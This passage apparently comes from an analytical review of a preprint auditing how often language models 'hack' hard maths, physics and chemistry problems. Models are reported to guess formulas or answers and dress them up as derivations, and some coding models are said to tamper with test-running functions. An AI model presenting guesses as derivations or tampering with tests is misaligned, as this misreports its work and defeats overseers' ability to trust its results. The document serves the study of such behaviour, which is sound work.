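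| Share of solutions flagged | Easy | Contest | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.5% | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| Physics | 2.0% | 15.9% | 26.9% |
| Chemistry | 3.9% | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| All subjects | 2.2% | 28.3% | 37.4% |
| All subjects, strongest models only | 2.2% | 16.1% | 26.3% |

Only leading models answered the easy problems, but much weaker models also answered the other two groups, so part of the rise to 37.4% comes from the change of models. The last row removes most of that effect by including only the strongest current version from each model family. The hack ratio still rises steeply, to 26.3%.

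The larger figures probably don't describe all eleven models. The preprint's overall hack ratio of 33.2% is the average for the six models in the original run. Ren and colleagues audited the other five later, and the average for all eleven is 28.6%. If each of the eleven had contributed equally to the table, their mathematics ratios would average 35.5%, but an average can't be lower than both of its parts, which are 38.3% for contest problems and 41.3% for HLE. The total of 3,528 also divides evenly among six models (588 each) but not among eleven.

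The three groups differ in source and kind of answer as well as in difficulty. In mathematics, almost all of the rise occurs between textbook and contest problems. The ratio was also lower on the easier items within each benchmark, which is better evidence for an effect of difficulty because source and format vary less there.

Models may still take shortcuts on easy problems, even though the ratio there is low. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) describes coding models that had learned in training to tamper with the function that runs the tests. On 353 new problems, one set of these models attempted this in about 90% to 99% of responses, whether the problems were easy or hard. But their code usually worked on easy problems anyway, so the share of responses in which the tampering hid a failed solution was 30 percentage points lower on the easiest third of problems than on the hardest third.

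Something similar could happen in mathematics. A model might guess the answer to an easy problem in its hidden reasoning and then write out a complete derivation, which the panel would pass. On a hard problem, it may have only the guess. Naboulsi sees the same pattern in invented citations, and describes both behaviours as increasing as it gets harder to succeed legitimately.

### Shortcuts that lead to wrong answers

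The hack ratio includes shortcuts that ended in a wrong answer, but Definition 1 requires a correct answer. The credited-hack share, which is the fraction of correct answers that the panel flagged, matches the definition. It ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an April 2025 OpenAI model that Ren and colleagues included as a deliberately weak reference.

The two measures differ widely for GPT-4.1. Out of 1,000 of its solutions, the panel would flag 604 for taking a shortcut. Only 101 of the 1,000 would have the correct answer, and about 44 of those would be hacked. The other 560 or so flagged solutions would have wrong answers, so only about 7% of GPT-4.1's shortcuts would lead to a correct answer.

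The panel would flag 220 out of 1,000 solutions from GPT-5.5, the most accurate of the eleven models. Of its 481 correct answers, about 101 would be hacked. GPT-4.1 therefore has nearly three times the hack ratio of GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 produces more than twice as many solution hacks in the sense of Definition 1, and it also gets more answers right without shortcuts.

According to Ren and colleagues, the credited-hack share "grows steeply as models weaken". This holds for the two least accurate models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 (28.8%), but among the other nine, the correlation between accuracy and credited-hack share is only about −0.2. For example, GPT-5.2 has a slightly lower share than GPT-5.5, even though its accuracy is 19.6% and GPT-5.5's is 48.1%.

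A clearer trend is that less accurate models resort to shortcuts more often when they can't solve a problem properly. Ren and colleagues measure this by excluding solutions that are both correct and clean, then calculating what share of the rest used a shortcut. This adjusts for weaker models failing more often and so having more occasions to try one. The share was 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 28% for Qwen3.7-Max, but 56% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 64% for GPT-4.1. Across all eleven models, its correlation with accuracy is −0.86.

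Stronger models' shortcuts also succeed more often. Claude Opus 4.7's answers were correct 43% of the time when the panel flagged the solution and 42% of the time when it didn't, so a correct answer from this model gives almost no indication of whether the model derived it.

### Rankings with and without hacks

Removing hacked answers changes the order of the leading models. This table ranks nine of the eleven by DAA, the share of solutions that are both correct and clean.

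| Model | DAA | Accuracy | Hack ratio | Credited-hack share | Correct but hacked, as share of all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 41.7% | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 37.5% | 45.6% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.8% | 45.7% | 22.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% |
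| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.1% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26.0% | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8% | 19.6% | 35.7% | 19.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.7% | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 4.4% |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is 1.2 points behind GPT-5.5 on accuracy but 3.7 points ahead on DAA. All three judges voted on both models, so the voting rule gives neither an advantage. But Kimi K3's DAA lead is small enough that several things could explain it.

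Kimi K3 produced no response to 7.2% of the problems, and it is unclear from the preprint whether these count as failures. If Ren and colleagues left them out, counting them as failures would reduce its DAA to 38.7%, barely above GPT-5.5's 38.0%. The same correction would lower DeepSeek-V4-Pro's DAA much more, from 34.8% to 26.9%, because it failed to respond to 22.7% of the problems.

The difference could also be due to chance. With 588 problems per model, its standard error would be almost 3 points if the two sets of results were independent, though it should be somewhat smaller because both models were tested on the same problems.

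Judging errors could also explain the 3.7-point gap. With 588 problems, about 22 mistaken flags on GPT-5.5's correct solutions would be enough. The panel wrongly flagged roughly one in six clean solutions in the experts' sample, and nobody has checked whether it makes this mistake equally often with both models. If GPT-5.5 writes shorter solutions, for example, the judges may be more likely to conclude that it skipped something.

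Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks fifth on accuracy and second on DAA, but the audit favored it. Because it is one of the three judges, a flag required both of the others to agree, a stricter condition than most other models faced. The lowest credited-hack share is 8.2% overall, but 11.0% (Kimi K3) among the models that all three judges assessed.

### Successive versions of the same model

Different companies' models differ in many ways besides ability, so Ren and colleagues also compared versions within three model families on 289 problems. They used a single judge for each family, chosen from outside it, which avoids the uneven voting rule. The judges differ in strictness, so the ratios can be compared only within a row of this table.

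| Family | Hack ratio, from oldest version to newest |
|---|---|
| GPT (5.1, 5.2, 5.4) | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro (2.5, 3, 3.1) | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus (4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8) | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

The GPT and Gemini models became more accurate and took fewer shortcuts with each version, but the latest drops in shortcut use are tiny. On 289 problems, the fall from 39.1% to 37.0% is about six solutions, and the fall from 14.9% to 13.4% is about four. Most of the evidence for a decline comes from the earlier drops in those two families and the large drop between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

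Claude Opus 4.8 reversed the trend in its family. In this comparison, its hack ratio was 15 points higher than Opus 4.7's, and it was also less accurate. Ren and colleagues found the reversal with every judge they tried, so it doesn't depend on a single judge.

However, the extra shortcuts hardly ever produced correct answers. In the larger set of contest and HLE problems, correct solutions that used a shortcut (solution hacks under Definition 1) made up 8.9% of Opus 4.7's solutions and 8.0% of Opus 4.8's. Solutions with a shortcut and a wrong answer rose from 12.0% to 30.2%. The credited-hack share rose only from 21.2% for Opus 4.7 to 23.7% for Opus 4.8, and the stricter condition for flagging Opus 4.7, a panel member, could account for that increase.

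### Types of shortcut and types of answer

When models hack a solution, they more often just assert a formula or an answer than search for one. The most vivid examples do involve searching, such as trying whole numbers in a quadratic or testing numbers near a sixth root for primality.

| Share of the subject's hacks | Formula guessing | Answer guessing | Numerical search | Pattern guessing | Enumeration | Other shortcut |
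|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 44.0% | 24.7% | 9.1% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Physics | 65.5% | 11.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 18.7% |
| Chemistry | 18.8% | 60.1% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 4.3% | 14.5% |

These shares are based on 682 hacks, but a ratio of 33.2% would imply roughly 1,170 among 3,528 solutions. The preprint doesn't explain the difference. The judges' strategy labels are also unreliable, because they matched the experts' labels in only about half of the cases that both judges and experts called hacks. Still, the contrast between formulas in physics and recalled substances in chemistry is large enough that it would remain even if many labels were wrong.

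Models also differ in the kinds of hacks they use. Formula guessing made up 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacks and answer guessing 9%, while for Claude Opus 4.7 the shares were 32% and 34%.

Ren and colleagues suggest that some kinds of answer are easier to search for than others. This could explain why the hack ratio was 16% on PHYBench, which asks for formulas, but 42% on HLE's mathematics questions. As a rough test, we can use the table to remove the hacks that rely on searching. Numerical search, enumeration and pattern guessing account for about a quarter of the mathematics hacks, and without them the ratio would still be about 32%, twice that of PHYBench. If we remove answer guessing too, since it also depends on having something to check, the ratio falls to about 21%. Easily checked answers could therefore explain most of the gap, but only if they encourage guessing from memory as well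 as searching.

*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* tested 27 language models on 15 question-answering benchmarks, with and without answer options, and found separate evidence that the form of an answer matters. Models trained to reason at length were especially good at using the options, and some scored much higher with them than on open-ended versions of the same questions. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably prevent this.

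PHYBench may also have a low hack ratio simply because it is easier than it looks. Ren and colleagues consider it one of the hardest benchmarks in their study, so its low ratio appears to be an exception to the effect of difficulty. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found that much of this apparent difficulty came from faulty grading. On a sample of 100 PHYBench questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5% with the benchmark's own grading program, and 89.9% after Ansari and colleagues removed 13 flawed questions and had a language model compare the answers. The program had given no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

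Ren and colleagues also used a language model to compare answers, so they may have avoided this fault. But if strong models can solve most of PHYBench, we would expect a low hack ratio from the effect of difficulty alone.

### Later models and independent audits

As of early October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the audit, and nobody appears to have published hack ratios for models released since. For example, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its new flagship model, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. That score is based on final answers, and the model is not among the eleven in the study. The hack ratio changed so much between successive versions of Claude that the older figures are a poor basis for predicting a new model's.

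The nearest independent check is Yeadon and colleagues' study of HLE physics questions. It used solutions from three of the eleven models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two of the 154 correct answers (1.3%) rested on an argument undermined by a false step. In Ren and colleagues' prompt experiment, the panel flagged 5.2% of the correct physics answers by Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 under the standard prompt. The two results are compatible because Yeadon and colleagues didn't count a missing derivation as an error. In both studies, few of these models' correct physics answers rested on a bad argument.

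Models that are now well out of date did much worse under a stricter standard. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* cites an analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When OpenAI's o1 gave the correct final answer, its whole solution was correct only 12.5% of the time. The figure was 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for DeepSeek R1. A solution failed if it had any serious flaw, not only if it took a shortcut.

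### Four prompts against shortcuts

A model that takes a shortcut might have been able to derive the answer. To test this, Ren and colleagues told models not to take shortcuts and measured how their scores changed. They used 336 contest and HLE problems and the three models on the panel (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), for a total of 1,008 solutions per prompt.

The ban-list prompt forbids the five named strategies. The necessity prompt requires proof that no other answer is possible. The guardrail prompt requires the same proof but permits search where search is the intended method.

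The pre-commit prompt is the strictest. The model must name the technique being tested and describe its derivation before looking for the answer, then mark each key step as derived or guessed. If it guessed any key step, it may not give an answer.

All four prompts let the model write "CANNOT SOLVE RIGOROUSLY" instead of an answer. Without this option, a model that couldn't find a derivation would have a reason to disguise its guess as one.

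| Prompt | Accuracy | Hack ratio | Correct but hacked | DAA | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 22.3% | 6.8% | 34.7% | 0.0% |
| Guardrail | 39.8% | 12.6% | 4.7% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Ban-list | 38.3% | 10.5% | 3.5% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Necessity | 37.6% | 9.6% | 3.5% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Pre-commit | 33.3% | 6.9% | 2.0% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Under the pre-commit prompt, accuracy fell by 8.2 points. Of these, 4.8 points came from correct but hacked answers, which dropped from 6.8% to 2.0% of solutions. The other 3.4 points, about 40% of the loss, came from correct, clean solutions, which use the kind of reasoning the prompt was supposed to encourage.

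Claude Opus 4.7 accounts for most of that loss. Its DAA fell from 41.2% to 33.0%, a drop of about 28 clean, correct solutions out of 336. GPT-5.2 lost about four and Gemini 3.1 Pro about two.

The guardrail prompt did much less damage, lowering accuracy by 1.7 points. Correct but hacked answers fell by 2.1 points, while DAA rose by 0.4. That rise is only about four solutions and could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the prompt reduced the number of clean, correct solutions overall.

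The guardrail also made the models' answers more reliable. Models abstained on 13.1% of problems, and the share of wrong answers fell from 58.5% to 47.1%. When models answered, they were correct 45.8% of the time, up from 41.5%. The pre-commit prompt led to many more abstentions but raised this figure only to 43.0%, because the models abstained on too many problems they would have answered correctly.

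The preprint's introduction reports that, under the strictest prompt, accuracy on "a challenging mathematics subset" fell from 50.6% to 37.3% and DAA fell from 41.2% to 35.2%. The appendix table for mathematics shows smaller falls, from 52.8% to 44.0% for accuracy and from 41.8% to 40.6% for DAA. The two sets of figures may describe different selections of problems, but the preprint has no table supporting the introduction's figures. The appendix figures are better to use because they come from the same experiment as the results above.

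On some contest problems, telling models not to take shortcuts led to more derived answers. In mathematics, DAA rose from 51.9% to 56.2% under the necessity prompt. In chemistry, it rose from 52.4% to 64.3% under both the guardrail and the ban-list, although with only 42 solutions per prompt, this is an increase from 22 to 27. Ren and colleagues take these cases as evidence that models can replace a shortcut with a derivation when a problem is within their reach.

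### Whether a flat DAA means that the ability was absent

For the hardest problems, Ren and colleagues conclude the opposite, that there was "little real capability to recover". They argue that if the models had been able to derive the answers they hacked, blocking the shortcuts should have increased DAA. It stayed almost unchanged.

The argument holds only if DAA stayed flat because models solved the same problems cleanly under both prompts. But gains and losses may have cancelled out. Suppose a model answers 42 of 100 problems correctly, 35 with clean solutions and 7 by hacking. Under the new prompt, it might keep all 35 clean solutions and abstain on the 7 problems it had hacked. Or it might derive 4 of those 7 and abstain on the other 3, but also abstain on 4 problems it had solved cleanly. DAA is 35% in both cases, although in the second the model could derive more than half of the answers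 it had hacked.

Telling these cases apart would require comparing each problem's results under both prompts, but Ren and colleagues published only totals. Their breakdown by subject suggests that some changes did cancel out.

| Change in DAA from the standard prompt, in points | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | +2.8 | −3.8 | +2.2 |
| Ban-list | +1.1 | −4.4 | +6.1 |
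| Necessity | +0.9 | −2.9 | 0.0 |
| Pre-commit | −1.2 | −5.8 | −4.3 |

Under the ban-list, overall DAA changed by 0.1 points, but it rose by 6.1 points in chemistry and fell by 4.4 in physics. These changes are hard to reconcile with the preprint's statement that DAA is roughly flat in every subject. Accuracy in chemistry also rose, from 37.2% to 39.3%, even though the models abstained on 21.3% of the problems.

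The models abstaining too often could explain the losses. In physics, they abstained on 6.1% of problems under the ban-list, while accuracy fell by 4.6 points. If most of the lost correct answers became abstentions, the models abstained mainly on problems they could solve. Ren and colleagues accept this explanation for physics and describe the lower DAA there as a drawback of the intervention.

If the prompts caused a similar loss in mathematics, they must also have produced new derivations there. Physics gives a rough idea of the loss, because few correct physics answers were hacked and there was little to convert. If the guardrail caused the same 3.8-point loss in mathematics as in physics, the observed rise of 2.8 points would be the net result of that loss and a 6.6-point gain from newly derived answers. The real loss in mathematics could be much smaller. The physics loss may also be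 overstated, since all four prompts are compared with the same standard run, and an unusually good run would make every prompt look harmful.

Models also differ in how readily they abstain. Under the pre-commit prompt, GPT-5.2 abstained on 33.6% of problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 10.4%. Naboulsi found that smaller open models almost never abstained when allowed to. Whether a model abstains therefore depends on how it responds to the option as well as on what it can derive.

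Another premise is that the models did the same amount of reasoning on the problem itself under every prompt. A model that may abstain can stop early, and under the pre-commit prompt it also has to describe its method and certify its steps. Either could reduce the reasoning it puts into the derivation. But a demand for rigour might make a model reason for longer, and then a flat DAA would be stronger evidence that the ability is missing.

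Providers' billing records could help settle this, because they show how many tokens (word fragments) a model processed, often including hidden reasoning. In *The Price of Thinking* (2026), Claude Sonnet at low effort correctly answered two problems from the 2025 AIME with about 10 billed tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning. On the problems in the same positions in the 2026 contest, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens, although its visible replies were still short. Ren and colleagues could have compared billed tokens between prompts, but they report no such figures.

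The argument also depends on the judges being equally accurate under every prompt. The prompts and the judges' instructions come from the same expert labels, so the prompts in effect reveal what the judges look for. The first version of the audit often misclassified text that resembled a derivation as a real one. If the new prompts led models to present guesses more convincingly, some hacks would count as clean, and the true DAA would be lower than reported. That would strengthen Ren and colleagues' conclusion, because models would have recovered even fewer derivations than the figures suggest.

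Finally, DAA can rise only if a correct derivation earns credit. Physicists reviewed 98 HLE physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt in one of Ansari and colleagues' runs. They attributed 86 failures to a flawed question or reference answer and only 8 to the model. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that replaces its guess with a sound derivation may lose a mark. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which three of Ren's co-authors helped write, presents a corrected version of HLE designed to reduce such errors, but Ren and colleagues describe their hard problems as coming from HLE itself.

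The experiment therefore supports only the narrower claim that, in a single attempt and with permission to give up, these three models didn't replace enough of their hacked answers with derivations to raise the overall DAA. Testing whether they could have would require giving them the problems they hacked again without the option to abstain, allowing several attempts, and having experts check the derivations. If the models still produced none, that would be much better evidence that they lacked the ability.
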